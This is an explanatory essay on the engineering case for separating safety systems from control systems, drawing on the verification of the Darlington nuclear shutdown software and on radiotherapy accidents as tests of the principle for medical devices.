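# Alan Wassyng and colleagues on separating safety systems from control systems

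## What is a separate safety system, and how were Darlington's licensed?

A safety system's only job is to detect dangerous conditions and bring a plant or device to a safe state, meaning one where the hazard is absent and the plant or device can remain. A control system runs the same plant or device in normal operation. Some designers build both functions into one system, while others put them in separate systems with little or no interaction. In *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*, Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2012) argue that a small safety system, isolated from the complex system that runs the plant, is simple enough for engineers to check by mathematical methods as well as by testing, and they expect this to make it easier to certify. Certification is a regulator's or assessor's decision, based on evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use.

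Alan Wassyng, Mark Lawford and Tom Maibaum are software engineers at McMaster University in Hamilton, Ontario, where they founded a centre for software certification in 2009. Their main example is the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto. Its shutdown systems, the safety systems that stop the chain reaction, were the first in Canada to run on software. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's page *Alan Wassyng*, he consulted for the utility Ontario Hydro, led one of the teams that analysed the shutdown systems' original code, and then became a senior member of the team that redesigned it. Lawford also worked on the shutdown systems, and Wassyng and Lawford (2003) review thirteen years of that work in *Lessons Learned from a Successful Implementation of Formal Methods*.

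Much of the evidence therefore comes from people who helped to build the example. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993) give an outside account in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, based on interviews with the utility, the designers, the regulator's reviewer and two academic consultants. The regulator paid for part of that survey.

### Control and shutdown in a reactor

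A reactor's control system starts the chain reaction and then keeps adjusting it. Its algorithms must maximize power within safe limits while keeping the plant stable, and they may reverse any action after the next reading. Darlington is a CANDU station, a Canadian heavy-water design. In CANDU stations, two computers run identical control programs, and the second takes over when checks find a fault in the first. Gilbert's 1985 article *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations* lists the computers' duties at Darlington, which include controlling boiler pressure, moderator temperature and the fuelling machines.

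A shutdown system does much less than a control system. It reads neutron levels, pressures, temperatures and coolant flow, compares each with a fixed limit, and shuts down the reactor when a value crosses its limit, which engineers call a trip. Once a trip begins, it normally runs to completion, so the software needs almost no logic for stopping halfway or recovering. Most of its algorithms are plain comparisons, and the rest handle simple timing, calibration and smoothing signals that hover near a limit. Needless trips are also a problem, because they force the utility to bring coal or gas plants on line to meet demand.

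Each of Darlington's four reactors has two shutdown systems, and either can stop the reactor by itself. Each consists of three channels with their own sensors and their own trip computer, and the reactor trips when two of the three channels call for it. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, explain that the two systems differ in hardware, programming language, development team and means of stopping the reactor. The differences guard against common-cause failure, the failure of several components from one shared cause. Craigen and colleagues give the particulars:

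| | Shutdown system 1 | Shutdown system 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Means of stopping the reactor | 32 neutron-absorbing rods drop into the core | Eight nozzles inject gadolinium nitrate, a neutron absorber, into the moderator |
| Trip computers | General Automation | DEC |
| Languages | FORTRAN and assembler | Pascal and assembler |
| One pass through the program | About 50 milliseconds | About 65 milliseconds |
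| Counting of the channels' votes | Relays outside the computers | Software |

A separate computer controls the reactor, with software more than ten times as large. Canadian regulations required the separation. The shutdown systems have fifteen computers per reactor, including those for display and testing. These computers communicate only over fibre-optic links, mostly in one direction. An operator can send calibration data to a trip computer, but an interlock outside the computers allows this in only one channel of each shutdown system at a time.

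### The first licence

Ontario Hydro ran the Darlington station, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) developed the shutdown systems, and the Atomic Energy Control Board was the regulator. In June 1982 the Board told Ontario Hydro that it had no objection in principle to software, provided the system stayed as simple as past designs. The engineers hoped software would lower costs, improve displays and allow late changes.

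They wrote the programs before they had precise requirements, working from a mixture of English and pseudocode that left room for engineering judgement. In October 1985 the Board objected that coding had begun before the specification came out. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, call the testing surprisingly rigorous for its time. But the Board had never assessed a software safety system, and its staff could not establish from the documents whether the code did what it should.

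In 1987 the Board hired David Parnas, a software researcher then at Queen's University in Kingston. Parnas concluded that nobody could properly review the software as it stood. He recommended rewriting it around information hiding, a design rule that each module should hide one decision likely to change, so that changing it later affects only that module. Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. Their code had a good test record and was modelled on the hardware shutdown system of the older Bruce station, and they thought rewriting it would be more dangerous than leaving it alone. By January 1989 the two sides had reached an impasse, and Parnas proposed a solution that kept the existing code.

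The analysts did the following for each shutdown system:

1. Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote a mathematically precise description of the behaviour they required, using the existing documents and the knowledge of reactor specialists.
2. One team worked backwards from the code. For every subprogram it produced a function table, a table that gives a function's output for each of several conditions which do not overlap and together cover every input.
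3. Another team, independent of the second, compared those tables with the description of required behaviour and analysed every mathematical difference to see whether it changed what the system would do.
4. The results went to the Board in a walkthrough under an independent moderator.

*Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* (Parnas, Asmis and Madey, 1991) presents the same approach from the regulator's side, as a systematic comparison of what a program does with what the engineers specified.

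The inspectors did almost all of the work by hand. They began inspecting the first shutdown system in August 1989 and the second in January 1990. Wassyng signed on for six weeks and stayed nearly ten months. At the peak, 25 to 30 people were at work, and Craigen and colleagues put the total at 35 person-years. The software was very small by present standards. Excluding comments, the first shutdown system had 1,362 executable lines of FORTRAN and 1,185 of assembler. In *Parnas Tables*, Bill Kelly, who took part in the work, shows a routine with 34 executable lines whose tables filled about 21 pages.

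Craigen and colleagues report in their survey that the shutdown computers cost about C$16 million including hardware, a quarter of it for verification. Kelly estimates more than $18 million for verification alone and upwards of $30 million in all, without a breakdown. Kelly's estimate is a rough multiplication, apparently sixty people at sixty hours a week for a year, which does not fit 35 person-years. The survey's figure looks more reliable, as it was gathered from the managers two years after the event. In both accounts, delay was the larger expense. The survey gives interest payments of C$20 million for each month the station stood idle, and a delay of at least two or three months.

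Participants also disagreed about what the money spent on the review had achieved. Parnas told the interviewers that the review had found a major error, caused by an ambiguous document, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro and AECL maintained that it had found no safety-related problems, and Kelly saw "no increase in safety". Craigen and colleagues partly agree with Parnas, noting that the engineers changed the code in a few instances where safety was at issue.

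The Board granted the licence for full power in February 1990. Its letter described the software as "acceptable for the present" but "unsuitable in the longer term" and asked for it to be redesigned after the parties had defined a proper standard. Until then, Ontario Hydro could not change the shutdown software. The Board considered it so hard to maintain that judging the safety of even a small change might require repeating the whole verification.

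### Verifying the redesign

For the 1990s redesign, Ontario Hydro and AECL first wrote the missing standard and then made checking part of the development. The engineers now described the requirements in function tables before anyone wrote code, used function tables for the software design too, and verified each stage against the previous one.

As an example of such a table, suppose that a sensor should trip when coolant pressure reaches 10.0 megapascals. The numbers are invented, but the form follows a real Darlington table for neutron power, reproduced in *Using Indexed and Synchronous Events to Model and Validate Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Ostroff and Hudon, 2015).

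| Pressure P, in megapascals (invented figures) | Sensor trip |
|---|---|
| P ≥ 10.0 | Tripped |
| 9.8 < P < 10.0 | Same as at the previous reading |
| P ≤ 9.8 | Not tripped |

The middle row provides hysteresis, which means that the output depends on earlier readings as well as the current one. Without it, a pressure that wavered around 10.0 would switch the output on and off many times a second. For example, the readings 9.7, 9.9, 10.0, 9.9 and 9.8 give not tripped, not tripped, tripped, tripped and not tripped, so the two readings of 9.9 have different results.

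A proper table must pass two tests. It must be disjoint, meaning that the conditions cᵢ and cⱼ of two different rows are never true together, and complete, meaning that c₁ ∨ c₂ ∨ c₃ is always true, so every input falls in some row. The pressure table passes both, because 9.8 belongs only to the bottom row, 10.0 belongs only to the top row, and every other pressure lies below, between or above these values and so falls in exactly one row. If the top row read P > 10.0, a pressure of exactly 10.0 would have no row, and the software would have no defined answer at the limit it is meant to guard. If the bottom row read P ≤ 9.9, a pressure of 9.85 would fall in two rows with conflicting results. PVS, a theorem prover (a program for constructing and checking mathematical proofs), generates both tests automatically for any table in its input, as *Formal Verification of Real-Time Function Blocks Using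 PVS* (2015) describes.

In the neutron-power trip, each of the eighteen sensors has a table of this kind, and another table trips the whole parameter if any of them has tripped. The limit has one of four values, depending on the reactor's operating mode. At start-up, every sensor counts as tripped until the software has completed its first response, which provides a "previous reading" that errs on the safe side.

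With the requirements in this form, the verifiers had to prove that the design met them. Lawford and Wassyng state the proof obligation as

REQ = OUT ∘ SOF ∘ IN

where the sign ∘ means that the function on its right acts first. IN turns physical quantities into the numbers that the computer reads. SOF, the software, turns those numbers into the numbers that the computer writes. OUT turns these into physical effects such as a trip signal. REQ is the requirement, which goes from physical quantities to physical effects directly. In words, sensor, software and output hardware together must give the same result as the requirement, for every possible input.

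Their example follows a temperature along this path. The coolant is at 500.3 kelvin, the sensor produces 3.4 volts, and a 12-bit converter turns the voltage into 2,785 counts (which fits a range of five volts divided into 4,096 steps). A module whose only task is to hide the hardware then converts the counts back into a temperature variable of 500 kelvin, so the rest of the software can work with temperatures, as the requirements do. The equation cannot hold exactly because 0.3 kelvin is lost along the way. The requirements therefore also specify tolerances within which the design must match them.

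Hardware-hiding modules also allowed the verifiers to cut the proof into pieces. They split SOF into an input part, a main part and an output part. Write AbstM for the translation of a physical input into its software counterpart, such as 500.3 kelvin into 500, and AbstC for the same translation on the output side. Three smaller obligations then replace the large one:

- SOFin ∘ IN = AbstM: the input modules recover the physical quantity.
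- SOFreq ∘ AbstM = AbstC ∘ REQ: the main part computes what the requirement demands.
- OUT ∘ SOFout ∘ AbstC = identity: the output modules produce exactly the effect that the software's variable stands for.

Substituting the first obligation into OUT ∘ SOFout ∘ SOFreq ∘ SOFin ∘ IN, then the second, then the third, leaves REQ. The third obligation also prevents AbstC from mapping "trip" and "no trip" to the same value, which would let a program that did nothing useful satisfy the second.

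The verifiers then divided the middle obligation by output and by data flow until each block was small enough to prove by itself. The redesigned first shutdown system had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and 60 modules, in about 40,000 lines of code, compared with about 22,000 in the original (both counts include comments). Across the redesign there were more than 200 blocks, and the verifiers proved roughly 70 per cent of them with PVS. They wrote rigorous arguments by hand for the rest, which involved timing or the order in which the program ran its parts.

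The team also repeated by hand everything the tools had done, for reasons Wassyng and Lawford (2005) give in *Software tools for safety-critical software development*. Under Canadian nuclear practice, developers could qualify a tool by building it as rigorously as the shutdown software itself or by showing a long record of reliable use. The first option was too expensive for tools with so few applications, and specially built tools had no such record. An error in an unqualified tool could hide an error in the design, so the tools could only supplement manual work. They were still useful because the team could rerun all the block proofs overnight after any change to the documents and see which ones failed. This directly addressed the Board's 1990 complaint that nobody could judge the effect of a change.

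The last step was to verify the code. Verifiers derived function tables from the finished programs by hand, as in 1989, but now compared the tables with a detailed design that programmers had followed line by line. Testing of the actual system continued, because a proof covers only a model of it.

The regulator agreed to the process beforehand, then audited a slice of the product rather than repeating all of this work. It chose the slice after development had ended and reviewed it in full. Because the developers could not predict which slice it would choose, Wassyng and colleagues regard a sound one as fair evidence about the whole product, and they recommend the method to other regulators. The method's strength depends on the regulator's confidence in the people and the process, which took years of close contact to build at Darlington.

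### The missing comparison

Darlington shows that engineers can verify a small, separate shutdown system from requirements to code, and that a regulator will license it on that basis. It is harder to tell whether separation made this possible, because nobody built an integrated control and shutdown system for Darlington and tried to verify it. In the 2012 chapter, Wassyng and colleagues say they "believe" that such a system would have been much harder to bring to the same quality.

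Comparing the two verifications cannot settle the matter either, because the shutdown systems were separate from the control system both times. The redesign differed from the 1990 effort in its method, which used precise requirements from the start, information hiding, and proof in stages. Even with full separation, the first verification took 35 person-years for a few thousand executable lines and helped delay the power station. Separation kept the problem small, but it did not make badly documented software easy to verify. An integrated system would plausibly have been worse, given how much larger the control software was, but that claim has to rest on an argument about complexity, because Darlington's record contains no such system.

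## Why should separating safety from control reduce complexity when dividing software into modules does not?

Wassyng and colleagues distinguish two kinds of complexity. Problem complexity is the complexity of the simplest complete and accurate version of the problem to be solved. Programming complexity is the complexity of the software as built, and poor design can push it far above problem complexity. In one business application they describe, more than 80,000 functions in the middle layer could call three functions in the database, while the layer above needed only five. Good design removes such excess. But Wassyng and colleagues conjecture that no technique can reduce a system's programming complexity below its problem complexity, and they call this the conservation of complexity.

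In numbered steps, their argument runs as follows:

1. Problem complexity sets a floor under programming complexity.
2. Dividing software into modules does not lower the floor. Each module is simpler than the whole, but engineers must also make the modules work together, and the complexity reappears in their interactions.
3. Separating safety from control leaves two systems with little or no interaction, so there is almost nothing to put back together.
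4. The safety system has a much smaller problem to solve than an integrated system would have, although the two separate systems together are no less complex than the integrated one.
5. Software becomes exponentially harder to analyse as it grows.
6. Engineers can therefore verify a separate safety system to a standard that they could hardly reach for an integrated one.

Wassyng and colleagues treat abstraction, which means leaving out detail to get a simpler model, much as they treat modules. It helps engineers think, but most of the detail has to return before the program can run. A partial description that covers only the safety requirements is simpler than a description of the whole, but it helps little if the code that meets those requirements is scattered through the finished program. Separating safety from control puts that code in its own system.

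### Measuring complexity

Wassyng and colleagues acknowledge that there is no accepted measure of either problem complexity or programming complexity. They use lines of code, which they admit is a flawed measure, only to show a broad difference in size. Darlington's shutdown systems have 30,000 to 40,000 lines, and its control system has more than 500,000, at least twelve times as many. The authors consider certifying a safety system of under 100,000 lines a very different task from certifying one of several hundred thousand.

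The argument depends on a difference in complexity between the two problems, but line counts describe only the programs. To infer that difference from line counts, Wassyng and colleagues assume that the larger program is not simply badly designed. That seems reasonable at Darlington, because the control system has to optimise power continually while the shutdown system mostly compares readings with limits. Once a trip starts, it must run to completion, and designers allow exceptions only where the extra logic is minimal.

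Some of the difficulty has moved from the shutdown software to the specialists who work out the trip limits. Wassyng and colleagues admit that the nuclear safety analyses behind these limits are not simple, and that the correctness of the scientific software used for them is still a research topic. Specialists can do this work in advance and check it without time pressure, so the trip computer needs only the resulting numbers. But even software perfectly verified to compare readings with the limits would not protect the reactor if the limits were wrong. The safety problem as a whole is therefore more complex than the small size of the shutdown software suggests.

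The conservation conjecture is harder to assess than the difference in size. Without a way to measure complexity, no experiment could show that a program had less than the supposed minimum. The conjecture is also close to true by definition, since no complete program can be simpler than the simplest complete one. Wassyng and colleagues offer problem complexity as a "definable and scientific" replacement for the simplicity urged by the computer scientists Tony Hoare and Lui Sha, but they also admit that nobody knows how to measure problem complexity. The two positions are hard to reconcile.

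### How fast analysis becomes harder

The claim of exponential growth holds for exhaustive search, in which a tool visits every state a program can be in. A program with n on-off variables has up to 2ⁿ states. Twenty variables allow about a million states, and forty allow about 1.1 trillion. A tool that checks a million states a second would need about one second for twenty variables and nearly thirteen days for forty.

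Proofs can grow much more slowly if engineers can split them into blocks. Suppose that the forty variables fall into four blocks of ten, and that each block also reads two variables from its neighbours. Each block then has 2¹², or 4,096, states to check, for a total of 16,384. Eighty variables in eight such blocks need 32,768, so doubling the program only doubles the number of states. The engineers must also prove any assumptions they make about each block's neighbours. Darlington's verifiers split their own proof into more than 200 blocks, so the experience of Wassyng and his colleagues counts against their general claim.

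Splitting software into blocks reduces complexity only while each block depends on few outside variables. If each block in the example read ten outside variables instead of two, the four blocks would have about 4.2 million states in total. Rushby explains in *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) that engineers can prove that component A behaves properly if B does, and that B behaves properly if A does, and can combine the two proofs under certain technical conditions. But people who design components separately rarely make assumptions that match. Rushby traces most failures of component-based systems to unintended or incorrect interactions, and says this is why the US aviation regulator certifies whole aircraft and engines rather than their parts. This supports Wassyng and colleagues' view that the hard part of a modular design remains in the interactions between modules, even if the difficulty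 does not always grow exponentially.

Jackson and Kang (2010), in *Separation of Concerns for Dependable Software Design*, reach a similar recommendation from a milder assumption about the effort of analysis. They define the trusted base of a critical property as all the code that engineers must examine to show that the property holds. This includes the code that establishes the property and any other code that might undermine it. The effort of analysing this code grows at least in proportion to its size, and they guess that it grows with the square of the size.

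Suppose engineers must establish k properties, each with its own trusted base of B lines. If the effort of examining code grows with the square of its size, the total effort is kB². If the engineers cannot tell which code matters to which property, they must examine all kB lines for every property, and the total rises to k(kB)². This is k² times as much, or 25 times for five properties. If effort were only proportional to size, it would rise by a factor of k, or five times.

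The same assumptions give a rough idea of how much work separation saved at Darlington. An integrated system of 540,000 lines would be 13.5 times as large as a shutdown system of 40,000. Analysing it would take 13.5 times as much effort if effort were proportional to size, and about 180 times as much if it grew with the square of size. The first verification of the shutdown software took 35 person-years. At the lower multiple, the integrated system would have taken several hundred, which would be impractical even without exponential growth.

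This version of the argument also works without the conservation of complexity, because it needs only three premises: the safety requirements are few, engineers can isolate the code that meets them, and analysis takes more work as the code grows. The conjecture still serves as a warning that the control system keeps its own complexity. It is also meant to answer designers who hope that better modules would make an integrated system just as easy to verify, but Jackson and Kang answer them more directly. A module boundary saves work only if engineers can show, without much work, that code outside it cannot affect the safety property. In a language such as C, a faulty module can overwrite another module's memory, so engineers may still need to examine code that has no role in safety.

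The weaker premises hold only in some systems. Jackson and Kang expect less benefit where the critical properties cover nearly everything a device does, as in an infusion pump. Rauhamäki, Vepsäläinen and Kuikka, in *Architectural patterns for functional safety*, note that keeping a safety system strictly simple rules out advanced safety functions. They recommend that the control system handle corrective actions, such as opening a relief valve before the pressure reaches its safety limit. This avoids needless shutdowns but makes the control system more complex.

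### Physical isolation and diversity

Wassyng and colleagues want the two systems to be physically as well as logically separate. Logical separation means that neither system can influence the other through data or software. This can be hard to show by examining code, but a logical connection needs a physical one, and an inspector can see whether a cable exists.

Physical isolation also simplifies maintenance. Whenever engineers change the control part of an integrated system, they have to show that the change does not affect the safety functions. Information hiding, the design rule used in the Darlington redesign, reduces this concern but does not remove it. Wassyng and colleagues add that isolation gives some protection against sabotage and cyber-attacks.

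Isolation is also meant to limit common-cause failures. A current Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission document, *REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities, Version 2* (2023), requires a safety system to fail on fewer than one in a thousand of the occasions when it is needed. Suppose that a control failure creates a dangerous condition once in ten years (an invented figure), and that the safety system fails exactly once in a thousand times, just short of the requirement. If the failures are independent, an unprotected accident happens about once in 10,000 years. If one control failure in a hundred also disables the safety system, the interval falls to about 900 years. A small amount of sharing between the systems can therefore cancel most of the benefit of a reliable safety system.

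Separation does not protect against a design error that two systems share. Two isolated computers running the same faulty program will give the same wrong answer to the same input, which is why Darlington's two shutdown systems differ. The Commission's rule requires this kind of diversity between systems that perform the same safety function, but designers must also weigh the disadvantages, such as more complicated maintenance or less reliable equipment.

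Rushby gives an example of how easily a shared part can make duplication ineffective. In a self-checking pair, two identical processors do the same calculation, and the pair shuts down if their answers differ. Using an automatic analysis tool, Rushby found that both processors can produce the same wrong answer even when neither is faulty. The part that distributes the input may send each processor a different wrong value, and the two values may produce the same output. Comparing the processors' inputs as well as their outputs fixes this problem.

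Operating-system kernels offer a weaker form of isolation. A microkernel is a small core that controls access to memory and passes messages between programs, while the rest of the operating system runs outside it. Wassyng and colleagues cite QNX, which is certified to safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four levels in the general safety standard IEC 61508, and seL4, which researchers have mathematically verified. If the kernel is correct, a faulty control program cannot overwrite the memory of a safety program on the same computer. The two programs still share a processor and a power supply, and both depend on the kernel.

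Older aircraft gave the autopilot and the flight management system separate computers, so a faulty autopilot could send bad data but could not stop the flight management system from calculating. Aviation is a demanding industry, but it has accepted shared computers and networks for many critical functions in newer aircraft, with partitions that stop one function from corrupting another or using up its processor time. Rushby describes efficient and highly assured partitioning products as available off the shelf. However, the partitions need many megabytes of configuration data, and they only block unplanned interactions, so engineers must still verify the planned ones.

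### The dispute over integration

Wassyng and colleagues report that some manufacturers of nuclear control systems want to combine safety with control, and even with plant management and billing. Others want redundant systems to communicate, to reduce the number of parts. Wassyng and colleagues see both as arguments from efficiency, and object that integration makes the safety function much more complex without making control much simpler. They also expect separation to cost less in the long run, because a simple safety system should need fewer corrections.

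Some manufacturers propose only partial integration. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, which developed Darlington's shutdown systems, kept the safety logic on separate platforms in a later reactor design. In *Evolution of the Enhanced CANDU-6 Monitoring and Control System Design*, Foster, Harber and colleagues (2011) explain that the control systems could use some signals from safety instruments, through isolating devices, to reduce the number of instruments. Some equipment also served both safety and control, with logic that gave safety commands priority.

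The Canadian regulator's objection in 2010 was partly about cost. In *Regulatory perspectives on software for nuclear applications*, a presentation to a software certification workshop connected with McMaster, Lojk and Zeng (2010) pointed out that control software normally has to meet a less demanding standard than safety software. If the two share a computer, IEEE 7-4.3.2 requires developers to build the control software to the safety standard as well. On Darlington's figures, the stricter standard would then cover about 540,000 lines of code instead of 40,000. Lojk and Zeng concluded that the extra development, certification and licensing effort would cancel any saving. They gave no cost figures, and their statement that certification work would grow "exponentially" needs the same caution as the claim in the 2012 chapter, but their basic point does not depend on the rate of growth.

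Rauhamäki and colleagues describe the same trade-off in industrial machinery and processing plants. Separation lets a company build the control system with its usual tools and uncertified components, but the company must develop, equip and maintain two systems. Their interviews with engineers suggest that separation is common in Finnish process plants, so many firms there seem to find it worth the expense.

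ABB, which sells safety and control equipment to the process industry, argues for integration. In *Providing independent layers of protection with integrated safety systems*, Duran and Johnson maintain that a system can perform both basic control and safety functions and still act as a completely independent layer of protection. ABB cites its own combined product, the 800xA High Integrity, as proof, saying that it keeps the functions separate within a shared architecture. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the aviation example makes the technical claim plausible.

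Much of the disagreement concerns one clause in IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard. Process Online's *Integrating control and safety* describes the clause as requiring the control system to be separate and independent to the extent that the safety system's functional integrity is not compromised. According to the article, several vendors read this selectively, as if the standard did not call for physical separation. In Control Global's *System 800xA Helps Wed Process Control and Safety*, Duran's version of the clause has "independent" but not "separate", which better fits ABB's reading.

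The advocates of integration have a stronger argument when they say that two separate boxes do not guarantee more safety, even when they come from different vendors. This point was made at a panel reported in Control Global's *Automation safety systems panel debates virtues of integrated interfaced safety systems*. Wassyng and colleagues would agree, since they ask for diversity as well as separation. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) leaves the choice to the buyer and offers guidance on where closer integration may undermine the required separation.

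The current Canadian rule, which covers applications for new water-cooled reactors, is less absolute than the complete separation that Wassyng and colleagues described in 2012. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Document History of REGDOC-2.5.2, Design of Reactor Facilities* lists version 2.1, of May 2023, as current. Version 2, published a month earlier, requires designers to separate functions that are not essential to safety and to show that they cannot affect the safety function. Safety functions "normally" run on separate processors. One system may serve both safety and control if, among other conditions, the plant never needs both functions at once and the whole system meets the stricter standard. Safety and control may also share sensors and their amplifiers if the designer can justify it, but electrical isolation must stop a fault in the control system from reaching the safety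 system.

### The condition for dropping the principle

In 2011 Wassyng and colleagues wrote that engineers might abandon separation if they achieved "complete mastery over software analysis for software of any size", but did not expect this in the foreseeable future. Tools had already improved since the Darlington redesign. Model checkers, which search a program's possible states automatically, could handle some industrial-size problems. Proof checkers could confirm the output of a theorem prover, so engineers might not have to repeat its proofs by hand. But most certification authorities still did not let engineers rely solely on an unqualified tool.

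AI-written proofs could fit into this arrangement because a proof checker examines every step, so engineers need to trust the checker and not the author of the proof. If AI makes it easy to prove properties of very large programs, the case for separation based on the effort of analysis becomes much weaker. Engineers would still need a precise statement of what the software must do and an accurate model of the plant. The lack of precise requirements was a large part of the trouble with Darlington's first licence, and a better prover would not have supplied them.

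Mastering software analysis would not prevent common-cause failures either. Even if an integrated program is proved correct, a failed processor, a flood or a sabotaged power supply can still disable control and safety together. The authors' condition is therefore too weak, because before merging the two systems, designers would also need a way to keep one physical fault from disabling both.

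## Would the principle work in medical devices and cars?

Wassyng and colleagues want designers of medical devices and cars to separate safety systems from control systems, as reactor designers do. Their most definite proposal is for radiation machines, which treat cancer with a beam that can also injure or kill. A doctor would enter a few simple values limiting the dose for a particular patient, and a small safety system would measure the radiation and keep the dose within the limit. This system would be completely independent of the software that drives the machine and of any billing system.

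The proposal carries over well from Darlington to radiation machines in two respects. The machines have an obvious safe state, with the beam off, and comparing a dose with a limit is as simple as most of the checks in a shutdown system. A needless stop is a nuisance, but staff can usually finish the treatment later.

### A limit on the dose

In an invented example, a doctor prescribes 60 gray (a unit of absorbed dose, one joule per kilogram of tissue) in 30 daily sessions of 2 gray each. The doctor enters limits of 2.2 gray for a session and 63 gray for the whole course. If a fault sets the machine to deliver 13 gray in each session, the safety system cuts off the beam about a sixth of the way through the first one. With only the 63-gray limit, the patient would receive 13 gray on each of four days, and the beam would stop during the fifth session. The 2012 chapter mentions only the "allowable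 dosage for a specific patient", which could mean a limit for each session or for the whole course. The example suggests that a session limit is essential.

Even then, the safety system would miss several kinds of error. A beam aimed at the wrong part of the body can deliver 2 gray to healthy tissue without reaching any limit. A dose that is too small would also pass, although it may leave the cancer alive. And if the doctor types 22 instead of 2.2, the session limit no longer protects the patient.

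Wrong limits and low doses have occurred together in practice. *Minimizing the Risk of Unintended Exposure from Newer Radiation Therapy Technologies*, a draft of the International Commission on Radiological Protection's *ICRP publication 112* (2009), collects accidents of this kind. In one, an interlock should have stopped treatment when the beam's output drifted, but the installer had apparently widened its tolerance to more than 10 per cent either way, to make the output easier to adjust, and had forgotten to change it back. Three patients received 12 per cent too little radiation before a routine morning check revealed the drift.

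The detector's position also matters. Radiation machines already monitor their own output, and IEC (1998), a safety standard for them that has since been replaced, covered both measuring the dose and ending irradiation. But the built-in monitor normally sits above the metal parts that shape the beam, so it cannot measure how much radiation reaches the patient. IPEM's *Towards Safer Radiotherapy* recommends that British centres also use detectors to measure the delivered dose at the beginning of treatment for most patients. The proposed safety system would make this occasional check continuous and could stop the beam.

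An accident at a French hospital shows why an automatic check would be useful. The hospital had been checking doses with an independent calculation and with diodes (small radiation detectors). In 2004 it replaced solid metal wedges, which weaken one side of the beam, with a moving part of the machine that has the same effect. It dropped both checks because the calculation software could not handle the new technique and the diode readings would have been much harder to interpret. Staff then confused the two kinds of wedge in the planning software. At least 23 patients received 20 to 35 per cent more than the intended dose, and ICRP attributes four deaths to the accident. A session limit 10 per cent above the prescription would have stopped all these overdoses, if the safety system could measure the new kind of beam correctly.

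Measuring it correctly is not easy. At another hospital, a physicist calibrated very narrow beams with a detector that was too large for them. The error affected 145 patients, with overdoses of up to about 200 per cent. If the hospital had calibrated a separate safety system with the same detector, both systems would have had the same error and agreed. An independent safety system therefore needs independent calibration.

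### The open shields

Wassyng and colleagues support their proposal with an accident involving the beam's shape. In their account, someone accidentally left the shields that focus the beam fully open, and the patient received a serious overdose. Because the machine was linked to the hospital's billing system, it retrieved the same settings at the patient's next visit and repeated the overdose. They say they have "no written documentation" of this and had only been told about it. They cite two *New York Times* articles from 2010.

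One of these articles, Bogdanich and Rebelo (2010) in *The Radiation Boom*, describes overdoses given to three patients at Evanston Hospital in Illinois. It does not mention a billing system. The machine sent its beam through a metal cone towards a small target in the head. Four metal jaws above the cone had to keep the beam narrower than the cone, but they had opened too far. The beam was four times too large, and radiation leaked past the cone into healthy brain tissue. A metal tray hid the jaws from the operators. The cause remained in dispute, but the treatment data had to pass through three computers: one for planning, one for checking the plan against the prescription, and one for controlling the machine.

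An accident in New York in March 2005, which the newspaper also covered in 2010, fits Wassyng and colleagues' account better. According to ICRP, a patient with throat cancer had four correct sessions before a doctor asked for a revised plan. The planning software failed while saving it, storing the new beam intensities but not the movements of the collimator leaves, the thin pieces of metal that shape the beam. Staff then treated the patient three times with the field fully open. The machine produced the amount of radiation calculated for small, moving openings, so the patient received a total of 39 gray. The hospital's procedures required a test of the revised plan before treatment, but staff ran it only after the third session, when they immediately saw that the leaf movements were missing.

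The faulty plan was in the treatment database, which is enough to explain why the error recurred. A link to billing may have existed, but both accidents can be explained without one. They do support Wassyng and colleagues' broader concern about treatment machines that depend on a chain of other computers.

The table applies the invented limits to these accidents as if each patient, except those at Evanston, had the prescription in the example. The Evanston patients received a single large dose, so their session limit would be slightly above that dose. The table assumes a detector on the patient at the centre of the beam, and adds a limit on how far the beam may open.

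| Accident | Limit on the whole course | Limit on each session | Limit on the beam's opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York: leaves missing | No effect: 8 gray from the correct sessions plus 39 makes 47, below 63 | Stops the beam early in the first faulty session | Stops the beam |
| Evanston: jaws too wide | Probably no effect | Probably no effect, because the excess fell outside the cone | Stops the beam |
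| French hospital: wrong wedge | Stops the beam between sessions 24 and 27 | Stops the beam in every session | No effect |
| Drifting output: dose too low | No effect | No effect | No effect |

A limit on total dose would therefore not have caught either of the accidents with open shields, though a session limit would have caught the one in New York. The safety system would have to measure the beam's shape to catch the Evanston accidents. That doesn't have to make it much more complicated. After those accidents, the two manufacturers released a software change that restricts how far the jaws can open. A separate system could enforce a similar maximum without access to the details of the treatment plan.

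Checking the beam's exact shape at every moment would be much harder, since the safety system would need the planned position of every leaf. If it read those positions from the treatment database, it could receive the same incomplete plan as the machine. Each further check also makes the safety system more complex, which weakens the case for separation, because that case depends on the safety system being simpler than the control system. Separation looks most useful here for enforcing a few coarse limits that prevent the worst overdoses, while hospitals continue to check aim, shape and low doses in other ways.

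### Two assurance cases for one device

In later work on medical devices, Wassyng and others applied separation to the evidence for safety, not to the design of the machine. *Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, 2023) divides the assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property such as safety. The paper's example is a machine made by Arrayus Technologies of Burlington, Ontario, which worked with the McMaster group. The machine destroys diseased tissue by heating it with focused ultrasound, guided by a magnetic resonance scanner. It is used to treat conditions including uterine fibroids, which are benign growths, and pancreatic cancer.

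Patients can respond differently to the same ultrasound, which makes it hard to write a single argument about the machine and its effects. Deevy and colleagues therefore write two. In the technological case, they argue that the machine delivers the right energy to the right point in space, and that it is safe for everyone around it, whatever the treatment. In the clinical case, they argue that this energy, used according to a particular treatment plan, has the intended effect on patients and does not harm them unacceptably.

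The clinical case lists the outputs that the treatment needs and refers to the technological case for evidence that the machine can deliver them. The technological case must never refer to a clinical case. For example, suppose the technological case shows that the machine can focus within 1 millimetre of its target. A fibroid treatment that needs 2 millimetres can rely on this result, and so can a later treatment that needs 1.5. A treatment that needs half a millimetre cannot, and the manufacturer would have to improve the machine or produce better evidence. (The distances are invented.)

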